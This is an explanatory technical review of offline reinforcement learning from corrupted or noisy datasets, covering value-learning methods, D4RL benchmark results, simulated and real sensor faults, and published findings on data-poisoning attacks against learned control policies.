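# Learning from corrupted or noisy offline datasets in reinforcement learning

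## Offline reinforcement learning and the data it relies on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions that earns as much reward as possible. Normally the program learns by acting, observing the result and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning (called batch reinforcement learning in older papers), it cannot try actions and must learn only from a fixed dataset of past behaviour, usually someone else's. Medicine is a common example. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a half-trained program cannot be allowed to treat patients, but treatment histories already exist.

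A robot that learns by trial and error and misreads a sensor once will probably pass the same spot again and get a better reading, while an offline learner has only the one reading. Data corruption, meaning any difference between what the dataset records and what happened, is therefore harder to overcome offline. Most standard methods were developed on simulator data, which is recorded fairly accurately, as Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*.

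### States, actions and values

Offline reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. This has states $s$, actions $a$, a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of each next state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward one step later worth $\gamma$ times as much. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the behaviour policy is whatever produced the dataset.

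Two functions measure how good things are under a policy. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state $s$ onwards. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum when the first action is $a$ and the policy takes over afterwards. Each determines the other:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V^\pi(s')\right], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q^\pi(s,a)\right].$$

The difference $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the advantage of an action: how much better it is than what the policy does on average.

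Take a cart in a corridor of three cells with a loading dock at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it earns 10 for reaching the dock. One logged trajectory runs: cell 1, right, 0; cell 2, right, 0; cell 3, right, 10; dock. Most offline methods cut such a trajectory into transitions:

| State $s$ | Action $a$ | Reward $r$ | Next state $s'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| cell 1 | right | 0 | cell 2 |
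| cell 2 | right | 0 | cell 3 |
| cell 3 | right | 10 | dock |

Cells 2 and 3 now each appear twice, once as a next state and once as a state. In a dataset stored this way, one copy can be wrong while the other is right.

### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates values from single transitions. For each transition, it computes the target $r + \gamma V(s')$, the reward plus the discounted value estimate for the next state, and moves the estimate for $s$ towards that target, typically by reducing the squared difference.

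In the corridor, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and every estimate starting at zero, the first sweep through the data changes only cell 3, because its target is 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10. On the second sweep cell 2 gets the target 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and on the third cell 1 gets 8.1. Values move backwards through the next-state column. Because the method fits one estimate to another, which is called bootstrapping, an error at one state spreads the same way.

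This much only evaluates the behaviour in the log. To improve on it, Q-learning assumes that the best available action follows, and uses the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Similarly, actor-critic methods train a separate policy network (the actor) to pick actions that have high values under the Q-network (the critic).

### Why unseen actions look too good

The maximum ranges over all actions, including those that nobody took, and taking a maximum over noisy estimates selects the ones that are too high. The corridor log contains no record of "left" in cell 2, but a neural network will still output a value for it. Suppose that value is 15, when the true value of going back a cell and then returning is about 7.3. The target for moving right from cell 1 becomes 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 instead of 8.1, and a policy that follows the estimates will go left at cell 2. If the network had output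 2 instead, the error would not have changed the target, because 2 would not have been the maximum.

An online learner would try "left", find itself in cell 1 with no reward, and revise the estimate. Offline, nothing corrects the estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the poor results of ordinary methods on fixed datasets largely to this mechanism. The learner fits its estimates on the actions of one policy and then uses them to judge another, a mismatch called distribution shift. Kumar and colleagues add that during training only the actions can be unfamiliar, because every next state in a target comes from the dataset, and that unfamiliar states become a problem only when the policy runs.

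That later problem also affects plain copying. Levine and colleagues give an older result for a policy trained by supervised learning on action labels that are all correct. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on states like those in the data, the best possible bound on its total mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2\epsilon$, because one early mistake can take it to states unlike those in the data, where it may keep making mistakes. If it could collect correct labels in the states it reaches, the bound would grow only as $H\epsilon$. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, ignoring constants, the first bound is 1,000 mistakes, which guarantees nothing because there are only 1,000 steps, and the second is one mistake.

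### Policy constraints and pessimism

Policy constraints are one of the two main ways offline methods handle distribution shift. They keep the learned policy near the behaviour policy, for instance by adding a term that rewards copying the logged actions. If the logged behaviour was mediocre, staying close to it limits the improvement.

Pessimism leaves the policy freer and lowers the value estimates wherever the data give little support. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, adds a penalty to the usual squared TD error:

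$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\mu$ is a distribution that favours actions with high current value estimates. Minimising the penalty lowers the values of the actions $\mu$ favours and raises the values of recorded actions. These effects roughly cancel for favoured actions that are well represented in the data, while favoured actions absent from the data end up with lower values. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of the policy at each state in the data is at or below its true value with high probability. The required $\alpha$ decreases as the number of records grows. They account for limited data in the proof, but assume that the records are genuine samples from the environment.

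Pessimism can also come from disagreement between Q-networks. Networks trained from different random starting weights agree about actions in the data, where the TD loss constrains them, and diverge elsewhere. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online method, with the minimum over $N$ networks in both the TD target and the policy objective. If the estimates for an action are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected minimum is about $m - c_N\sigma$. By their approximation, $c_N$ is roughly 0.6 for two networks, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for 500, so a larger ensemble penalizes uncertainty more heavily.

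An and colleagues' plain version, SAC-N, beat CQL, but on one dataset it needed 500 networks to learn stably. They found that it needed so many because the networks' gradients with respect to the action tended to align. Along a direction where the gradients are all the same, the networks' estimates do not diverge, so unseen actions in that direction are not penalized. Ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC) adds a term that pushes the gradients apart, and needs as few as a tenth of the networks.

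Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, criticise SAC-N and its relatives for training all the networks towards one shared pessimistic target. They show mathematically that this can turn the penalty into a bonus. They then simulated 1,000 small random problems, excluded those in which the iteration would diverge, and found 221 where this happened. Their method, Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG), gives each network its own target and applies the pessimism afterwards, by training the policy on the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation.

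### Methods that imitate

Behaviour cloning (BC) is the simplest offline method. It uses supervised learning on the dataset, with the state as input and the recorded action as the label. It ignores rewards, so it has no TD target that could be wrong, but it also does not distinguish good recorded actions from bad ones.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) keeps TD learning but never asks for the value of an action outside the data. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum over all actions with an upper expectile over the recorded ones. An expectile is a lopsided average. It minimises the loss

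$$L_2^\tau(u) = \left|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\right|u^2,$$

where $u$ is the gap between a data point and the estimate, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when the point lies below the estimate and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.5$ this gives the ordinary mean. For larger $\tau$, points above the estimate weigh more. If two recorded actions in a state are equally common and worth 0 and 10, the expectile is 5 at $\tau = 0.5$, 7 at $\tau = 0.7$ and 9 at $\tau = 0.9$; as $\tau$ approaches 1 it approaches the best recorded action. IQL fits its two value functions with

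$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L_2^\tau\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)\right],$$

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\right].$$

The method uses two functions, $Q$ and $V$, because applying the expectile directly to the TD targets would make a poor action look good if it once happened to lead to a good state. The ordinary squared loss for $Q$ averages over such luck, and the expectile in $V$ is taken only over actions.

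The policy comes last, by weighted copying:

$$L_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)\log\pi(a|s)\right].$$

Kostrikov and colleagues print this without the minus sign, so they maximise it. With $\beta = 3$, their setting for the locomotion tasks, a recorded action with an advantage of 1 gets a weight of about 20, and one with an advantage of −1 gets about 0.05. At $\beta = 0$ the formula reduces to behaviour cloning. In practice they train two Q-networks and use the lower of the two estimates when fitting $V$ and the policy, which is a milder form of the ensemble minimum. They train the value functions without using the policy.

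The Decision Transformer (DT), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, drops value functions entirely and keeps trajectories whole. It is a sequence model of the kind behind language models. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, write its input as

$$(R_0, s_0, a_0, R_1, s_1, a_1, \ldots, R_{T-1}, s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}),$$

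where the return-to-go $R_t$ is the undiscounted sum of rewards from step $t$ to the end of the trajectory. In the corridor it is 10 at every step. The model reads a window of the last $K$ steps, which I'll denote here by its history $h_t$ of earlier returns, states and actions, and learns to reproduce the recorded action:

$$L_{DT} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\left\|\pi_\theta(h_t, R_t, s_t) - a_t\right\|^2\right].$$

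At run time, the user specifies the desired return, and the model outputs the actions that went with such returns in the data. The model therefore takes rewards as an input, and training never uses one estimate as the target for another.

### The D4RL benchmark

Nearly all the experiments on corrupted data start from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets with a matching simulator for each task. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) chose simulators for it because one cannot reliably tell from a fixed real-world log how a new policy would have performed. Three groups of D4RL tasks are relevant to this report.

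- **MuJoCo** (the name of a physics simulator) has simple robots learning to run or hop: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The "medium-replay" datasets contain everything a SAC agent experienced on its way to middling skill, so they mix clumsy and competent behaviour. In the first release they held between about 101,000 and 201,000 transitions, against a million in the "medium" sets. The "expert" datasets hold trajectories from a fully trained policy.
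- **Adroit** has a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom, which must hammer a nail, open a door, twirl a pen or move a ball. People supplied 25 demonstrations per task; the much larger "expert" sets come from a trained policy.
- **Kitchen** has a robot arm that must bring a microwave, a kettle and other household items into a required arrangement. All its data come from human demonstrations. The "complete" set has only 3,680 transitions.

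Results appear as a normalised score:

$$\text{score} = 100\times\frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}.$$

A random policy scores 0 and the reference expert scores 100, though a policy can score outside that range. The reference differs between task groups, so a 60 in Kitchen is not equivalent to a 60 in MuJoCo's Hopper task. The reference for MuJoCo is a trained SAC agent, for Adroit it is a policy trained from human demonstrations and then improved by reinforcement learning, and for Kitchen it is an estimate of the highest possible score.

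On this scale the cost of distribution shift is easy to see. Fu and colleagues trained ordinary SAC on the fixed "medium" data, with no remedy of any kind, and it scored −4.3 on HalfCheetah and 0.8 on Hopper. Behaviour cloning scored 36.1 and 29.0 on the same data. With the remedies in place the order reverses, as the clean-data scores that Kostrikov and colleagues report for the medium-replay sets show:

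| Medium-replay (v2), clean | BC | DT | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 36.6 | 36.6 | 45.5 | 44.2 |
| Hopper | 18.1 | 82.7 | 95.0 | 94.7 |
| Walker2d | 26.0 | 66.6 | 77.2 | 73.9 |
| Mean | 26.9 | 62.0 | 72.6 | 70.9 |

The dataset version matters because scores on the first version are generally lower than scores on v2. Kostrikov and colleagues found that earlier papers had compared their own v2 results with other methods' scores on the first version. They also found that Kitchen and Adroit do not distinguish well between methods, even with clean data. Summed over the three Kitchen tasks, IQL scored 159.8 and plain behavioral cloning scored 154.5.

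### Bad training data and bad test conditions

"Robust" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. Much of the work on robust offline reinforcement learning concerns test-time robustness, where the training data are clean but the deployed policy faces a noisy sensor, an attacker who perturbs its observations, or a changed environment. In training-time robustness, the policy learns from corrupted data and then runs in an undisturbed environment. Yang and colleagues use this distinction to separate their study of corrupted datasets from earlier work. Success at one kind of robustness is not evidence of the other, since a policy trained to withstand noisy observations may still have learned from false rewards. Xu and colleagues test both together by training on corrupted trajectories and then perturbing the policy's observations at test time.

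## What can be wrong in an offline dataset

Experiments on corrupted data reproduce only a few of the ways a dataset can differ from what happened. Corruption varies in which element of a record is wrong, how many records are wrong and by how much, whether the errors are independent, and whether someone chose them.

### One transition, corrupted four ways

Suppose a cart runs along a straight track. Its state is its position in metres and its speed in metres per second, the action is an acceleration, and the log has ten rows per second. At one moment the cart is at 2.00 m, moving at 0.50 m/s, and it accelerates at 0.40 m/s². A tenth of a second later it is at 2.05 m, moving at 0.54 m/s, and it has earned a reward of 1. Each of the other rows in this table has an error in one element:

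| | State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | (2.00, 0.50) | 0.40 | 1 | (2.05, 0.54) |
| Wrong state | **(2.40, 0.20)** | 0.40 | 1 | (2.05, 0.54) |
| Wrong action | (2.00, 0.50) | **0.10** | 1 | (2.05, 0.54) |
| Wrong reward | (2.00, 0.50) | 0.40 | **−17.2** | (2.05, 0.54) |
| Wrong next state | (2.00, 0.50) | 0.40 | 1 | **(1.33, 0.60)** |

A wrong state pairs a real outcome with a situation the cart was never in. A wrong action attributes the outcome to a much gentler push than the cart received. A wrong reward makes an ordinary step look like a serious failure. A wrong next state makes the cart appear to jump 0.67 m backwards while moving forwards. Researchers call this last error dynamics corruption, because the learner uses the next-state column to infer where actions lead.

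### The standard simulated noise

The errors in the table follow the protocol that Yang and colleagues used and that much later work has adopted. The experimenter picks an element, a corruption rate $c$ and a corruption scale $\epsilon$, selects $cN$ of the $N$ transitions at random, and changes the chosen element in each. For a state with $d$ dimensions the change is

$$\hat{s} = s + \lambda\odot\mathrm{std}(s), \qquad \lambda\sim\mathrm{Uniform}[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^{d},$$

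where $\mathrm{std}(s)$ is the standard deviation of each dimension over the whole dataset and $\odot$ multiplies dimension by dimension. Actions and next states get the same treatment. If the standard deviations are 0.8 m for the cart's position and 0.3 m/s for its speed, then a draw of $\lambda = (0.5, -1.0)$ moves the state from (2.00, 0.50) to (2.40, 0.20), as in the table.

The usual setting is $c = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 1$. The formula then allows a change of at most one standard deviation of the data, though papers tend to describe this as noise at a scale of one standard deviation. A uniform variable on [−1, 1] has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, so the typical change is a little over half a standard deviation of the data. However, the noise affects every dimension of the chosen element at once, which a single broken sensor would not do.

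Rewards are an exception. The protocol replaces the true reward with a number drawn uniformly from $[-30\epsilon, 30\epsilon]$, regardless of the task's normal reward range. Yang and colleagues explain that offline methods tend to withstand small random errors in the reward and fail on large ones. The factor of 30 therefore reflects how much error it takes to make the methods fail and doesn't estimate how wrong real rewards are.

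This reward noise is also less harmful than it looks. The substituted numbers average zero, so at $c = 0.3$ the average recorded reward for any state and action is 0.7 times the true one. Shrinking every reward by the same factor does not change which policy is best. The harm comes from the extra variance, but a learner that could average over enough records would still find the best policy.

Adversarial corruption keeps the same rate and limits but chooses the changes instead of drawing them at random. Broadly, it searches within $\pm\epsilon$ standard deviations for the changes that minimize the record's value, as estimated by a value function trained on the clean data. For rewards, the protocol skips the search and replaces $r$ with $-\epsilon r$. Averaging as before gives an expected reward of $(1 - c(1+\epsilon))\,r$, which is $0.4\,r$ at the usual setting. The best policy is still the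 best on average, and would remain so unless more than half of the rewards changed sign.

Two details complicate comparisons between random and adversarial results. At equal $\epsilon$, the adversarial changes are probably larger as well as better aimed, because a search for the worst value often ends at the edge of the permitted range, while a random draw usually falls well inside it. Also, Yang and colleagues took their value function from an EDAC agent, while Xu and colleagues took theirs from an IQL agent, so the same $c$ and $\epsilon$ produce different adversarial datasets in the two studies.

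Yang and colleagues also define a mixed corruption, in which they independently select $cN$ transitions to corrupt for each of the four elements. At $c = 0.3$, only $0.7^4$, or 24%, of the transitions contain no errors, so a "30% corruption rate" affects 76% of the records. Theoretical work often avoids choosing a rate and scale by summing the corruption over all samples, which gives the cumulative corruption level $\zeta$.

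### Transitions and trajectories

A dataset stored as separate transitions has four elements that can be wrong: the state, action, reward and next state. A dataset stored as trajectories doesn't need a next-state column, because the next state of one step is the state of the following step.

Xu and colleagues count three independent elements, the state, action and reward, because each next state is also the state of the following transition. If the cart's recorded state at step 5 is wrong, the same error appears as the next state in the transition from step 4 and as the state in the transition from step 5. The return-to-go that the Decision Transformer uses is not a fourth element, since the software computes it from the rewards.

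The meaning of "30% state corruption" depends on the data format. In the transition format, it alters the state in 30% of the transitions and leaves every next state correct. In the trajectory format, a transition is intact only if the states at both of its ends are intact, so about $1 - 0.7^2 = 51\%$ of the transitions contain a wrong state, a wrong next state or both. At the same nominal rate, a method that learns from transitions therefore faces considerably more damage in Xu and colleagues' experiments, which use the trajectory format, than in Yang and colleagues', which use the transition format. Some of this damage is also dynamics corruption, since it alters next states.

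Most real logs probably resemble the trajectory format. A sensor takes one reading per step, and software later copies it into both the state and next-state columns, so any error in the reading appears in both. A next state is wrong on its own only if the copying goes wrong, as when a script joins the last state of one episode to the first state of the next.

### Faults in sensors, people and logging software

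Sensors tend to fail in more regular ways than the simulated noise. Here are five consecutive position readings, in metres, for the same cart as it keeps accelerating:

| | 0.0 s | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 2.00 | 2.05 | 2.11 | 2.17 | 2.23 |
| Standard noise on two readings | 2.00 | 2.05 | 2.63 | 2.17 | 1.91 |
| Bias of 0.10 m | 2.10 | 2.15 | 2.21 | 2.27 | 2.33 |
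| Drift of 0.02 m per reading | 2.00 | 2.07 | 2.15 | 2.23 | 2.31 |
| Stuck after the second reading | 2.00 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Two dropped frames, stored as zero | 2.00 | 2.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.23 |
| Delay of two steps | 1.91 | 1.95 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 2.11 |

The standard noise produces jumps that no cart could make. Bias, drift and delay produce smooth, believable sequences with small errors. The delay, for example, shifts the recorded position by about 0.1 m, an eighth of a standard deviation. But it also pairs every action with movement from two steps earlier, and the stuck sensor adds many examples of a cart accelerating without changing position.

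*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a suite of simulated tasks with settings for many such faults. These settings can delay actions, observations and rewards by a chosen number of steps, set values to zero for several steps, hold them fixed, or repeat actions. The standard protocol for corrupted datasets has none of them. But missing frames are common enough in remotely operated robots that *OnDeFog* (2026) treats them as a permanent problem of the field, and researchers have trained some sequence models specifically to cope with them.

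In *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023) released datasets from a cluster of real three-armed robots that push and lift a cube. Each pushing dataset contains 16 hours of data, or 2.8 million transitions. The robots act 50 times a second, but the cameras update the cube's position and orientation only 10 times a second, and each estimate typically arrives 100 to 200 milliseconds after the images are taken. An estimate can be 300 milliseconds old before the next one replaces it. A row in the log can therefore combine fresh joint angles with a cube position from 5 to 15 rows earlier. Gürtler and colleagues also mention tracking errors from accumulating dust, and temperature effects on the sensors.

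Shanliang Qian, who shared third place in a contest described in *Real Robot Challenge 2022* (2023), ran into the same problems with data from these robots. He reported that the vision system sometimes had long delays and gave noisy estimates of the cube's pose. He checked the delay and tracking confidence of each new estimate, then either blended it into a moving average or kept the previous estimate. He could do this because the observations include both figures, whereas many logs would have only the pose estimate.

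It is hard to tell from the scores how much these faults reduce performance. On expert data for the pushing task, behaviour cloning succeeded in 83% of attempts in simulation and 74% on the real robots, while IQL succeeded in 88% in simulation and 75% on the real robots. The experts who produced the data did almost equally well in both settings, at 95% and 92%. But the real robots have soft fingertips and other physics that the simulator lacks, so corrupted records cannot explain the whole gap.

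The learned policies also ran with the same cameras that had recorded the data. A policy trained on late cube positions will also get late cube positions when it runs, so the log reflects the conditions it runs in. The benchmarks on corrupted data instead train policies on bad readings and test them on perfect ones. Similarly, a constant bias may do no harm while the biased sensor stays in use, but it does harm once someone recalibrates the sensor, or if the dataset pools several robots whose biases differ.

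People introduce other kinds of errors. Yang and colleagues give the example of annotators who rate a language model's answers and, by accident or on purpose, assign high rewards to harmful ones. A separate literature covers errors in preference labels. In a hospital, a nurse might enter a dose an hour after giving it, which makes the patient appear to improve before the treatment. Logging software can make the same mistake across a whole file if two clocks disagree or a column shifts by one row. Every record is then wrong because it combines correct measurements that don't belong together.

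A single fault can also corrupt several elements of the dataset. The walking robot in *RealAnt* (2020) gets its body position from a camera, and the software calculates the reward from that position. A tracking error therefore corrupts the state and the reward in the same direction. For example, if the camera places the robot too far forward, the reward for moving forward is also too high. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers errors in all elements at once and names sensor failures as a source.

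### Independent and correlated errors

The main thing missing from the standard noise is correlation. Take $n$ readings whose errors have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and suppose that any two of the errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + (n-1)\rho\right).$$

If the errors are independent, $\rho = 0$, and averaging 100 readings reduces the standard deviation to $\sigma/10$. At $\rho = 0.1$, the standard deviation of the average is still about $\sigma/3$, so the 100 readings are worth roughly nine independent ones. The variance of the average never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, however many readings there are. In the extreme case, all readings share the same bias, and averaging does not help at all.

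Each change in the simulated noise is drawn independently, and the errors average zero in each dimension. A learner can therefore average over errors in the rewards and next states, which form the TD target. Noise in the state is harder to handle because it alters the input to the value function and does not simply cancel. A method that does well on the simulated noise may do so by averaging, which would give it no particular protection against a drifting sensor or delayed camera images.

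A few studies depart from the standard recipe. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) corrupts the usual 30% of records in the offline data, but in a later phase of online learning it corrupts whole trajectories, each with a probability of 50%, so errors in that phase occur in consecutive steps.

*Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) includes truncated trajectories among the dataset faults it tests. Truncation removes records, an effect that adding noise cannot reproduce. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, truncation lowered the performance of an ordinary fine-tuned policy by 6.7 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for noisy actions and 3.5 for wrong labels. All three faults together lowered it by 12.9 points, less than the 15.3-point sum of their separate effects. The ranking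 depends on how severe each fault was, so it says little about which kind is worse in general, but truncation clearly belongs on the list of faults.

Broader robustness benchmarks also include delay, though as a test condition. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 robust methods under 273 kinds and degrees of disturbance, including delays between sensing and acting.

### Accurate records that look wrong

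A dataset can be full of bad decisions without containing any errors. For example, if the cart wrongly brakes just short of the dock and the log records that it braked, the record is accurate and is useful evidence of what braking does.

Papers do not always distinguish poor behaviour from corrupted records. In a section on "corrupted" offline data, *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) changes the data-collection rule so that 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions are uniformly random. If the simulator carried out those actions, as the change of rule suggests, the dataset is an accurate record of poor behaviour. Under standard action corruption, the dataset lists a different action from the one the robot took.

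The two call for different responses, because a method that uses rewards can learn from accurate records of failure. Gürtler and colleagues tested this on their robots by mixing expert trajectories with an equal number from a weaker policy with noisy actions. On the real pushing task, behaviour cloning fell from 66% to 48%, as expected of a method that copies everything. Critic-regularised regression, which uses learned values to decide which recorded actions to copy, rose from 78% to 84%. IQL changed little, from 70% to 68%. Gürtler and colleagues conclude from their experiments as a whole that weak trajectories interfere with all the methods, but on this task the effect depended on the method.

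Records can also disagree because the environment changed. Suppose the cart's wheels wear down over a year, so that the command that added 0.04 m/s in January adds only 0.03 m/s in December. The January and December records disagree even though both are correct. One way to model this is to add a hidden parameter $z$ that stays fixed during an episode and changes between episodes, so that the next state follows $P(s'|s,a,z)$. The learner infers $z$ from the trajectories and treats it as part of the state. A method that treated the disagreement as corruption and discounted the records in the minority might throw out the December data, which best show how the cart behaves now.

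It may be impossible to tell from the log alone whether the data are corrupt or the dynamics have shifted, because either could produce the same numbers. For example, Gürtler and colleagues note that heat changes both sensor readings and motor responses. If the readings change, the data are corrupt, but if the motors change, the data are accurate and the dynamics have shifted.

Changes that begin only after training, the subject of *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), are a matter of test-time robustness.

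### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker can tamper with a dataset before anyone trains on it. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who trains on openly shared data and an attacker who supplied or processed some of it. The attacker wants the resulting policy to earn as little reward as possible. To avoid detection, the attacker can alter only a small share of the dataset, and only by small amounts.

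The attacker needs no expertise in robotics or driving, but Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker can train an agent beforehand to get a rough idea of what the victim will learn. Some other studies assume more, including control over the conditions in which the finished policy runs, which is much harder to get than access to a shared file.

Zhou and colleagues found that altering 1% of a dataset to reduce its coverage of rare behaviour could lower an agent's performance by 90%. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) reports that, in 27 of 28 comparisons on the Walker2d task, concentrating a small total amount of change on the most influential records did more harm than dividing it equally among the altered records.

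On this evidence, the damage depends heavily on which records are corrupted, as well as on the corruption rate and scale. The standard adversarial protocol applies carefully chosen changes to randomly selected records, so a good score under it does not show that a method can withstand an attacker who also chooses the records.

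## How corrupted records distort temporal-difference learning

Because TD learning bootstraps, a corrupted record can distort the value estimates of states whose own records are all correct. The harm depends on which element of the record is wrong and how the algorithm uses its estimates.

### One misread next state

Suppose a dataset has three records of the same action in a state B. Each time, the action earned nothing and led to a state worth 1, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the correct target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In one record, however, a sensor fault has replaced the next state with one worth 10, which makes that record's target 9. The squared loss is smallest at the mean of the targets:

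$$\frac{0.9 + 0.9 + 9}{3} = 3.6.$$

One wrong record has made the estimate for B four times too high. In state A, the only recorded action leads to B and earns no reward. A's records are all correct, but its target is 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 instead of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The target for a state one step before A is 2.92 instead of 0.73.

The error shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ with each step back, from 2.7 at B to 2.43 at A. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, it shrinks slowly. Yang and colleagues train with $\gamma = 0.99$, so 37% of an error remains after 100 steps. A's records are correct, so checking them would not reveal the problem.

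Upward errors can also distort IQL's estimate more than downward errors of the same size. If the three records contain slightly different actions, IQL's Q-network may fit each target separately, and $V$ then takes an expectile of 0.9, 0.9 and 9. At $\tau = 0.7$ this is about 5.3, which is worse than the mean of 3.6. An equally large downward error would change the 9 to −7.2 and lower the expectile only to about −0.5, compared with −1.8 for the mean. The upward error thus moves the expectile about three times as far as the downward one. The maximum in ordinary Q-learning is even more lopsided, since it would return 9 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

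A reward that was 8.1 too high would have changed B's target by the same amount as the misread next state did. A wrong state or action, by contrast, leaves the reward and next state intact but attaches them to the wrong input.

### How much standard methods lose

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each element on standard methods. They took the medium-replay datasets for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper and applied the standard random noise to one element at a time, at the usual rate of 30% and scale of one standard deviation. They trained each method with four random seeds and tested it in a clean simulator. This table averages their scores over the three tasks:

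| Method | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 23.7 |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 | 23.5 |
| MSG | 2.1 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 7.2 | 17.0 |
| CQL | 23.7 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 9.9 | 35.5 |
| SQL | 3.3 | 64.1 | 42.6 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| IQL | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 | 43.6 |

SQL is a relative of IQL that also learns values only from recorded actions.

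EDAC and behaviour cloning have almost the same overall average, but EDAC's scores varied widely with the type of corruption. On Hopper, it scored 100.8 with noisy actions and 0.8 with noisy next states. Corruption also reversed the ranking of EDAC and IQL. EDAC lost 68.5% of its clean score and IQL lost 31.2%, which implies that EDAC had the higher average on clean data, about 75 to IQL's 63.

Behaviour cloning lost only 0.4% overall, partly because it does not use rewards or next states. Noise in those two elements, which made up half of the settings, could not affect it, and its scores for them are identical. Noisy states lowered its average from 23.8 to 21.5, while noisy actions apparently raised it to 25.7, so the two changes largely offset each other. With four seeds, the rise may well be chance.

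Yang and colleagues describe next-state noise as the hardest to withstand. That is true of CQL and IQL, but MSG and SQL did even worse with noisy states, and EDAC failed with both kinds of noise. Unlike target noise, state noise does not average out. In linear regression, noise in the input flattens the fitted slope, which would lose about 9% at this rate and scale. A TD method feeds the same noisy input to its value functions and its policy, then bootstraps from the result.

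Performance under corruption also depends on the dataset. On "medium-expert" data, which are half expert and half medium demonstrations, IQL scored 69.7 on Hopper with noisy next states, compared with 1.3 on medium-replay. Its average over all settings rose to 81.5. EDAC and MSG still averaged only 19.4 and 7.6, below behaviour cloning's 69.3.

### Heavy-tailed targets

IQL's collapse on Hopper led Yang and colleagues to examine the TD targets themselves. After training IQL for three million steps, they sampled 2,048 records and computed the kurtosis of the targets $X_i$:

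$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(X_i-\bar X)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(X_i-\bar X)^2\right)^2}.$$

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Because of the fourth power, a few distant values can dominate the result, and a distribution with many such values has heavy tails. If 99 targets out of 100 are 0.9 and one is 9, the kurtosis is about 98. In the three-record example it is only 1.5, because a value that makes up a third of the data is not rare. Kurtosis therefore measures how much of the spread comes from rare extremes, not how wrong the mean is.

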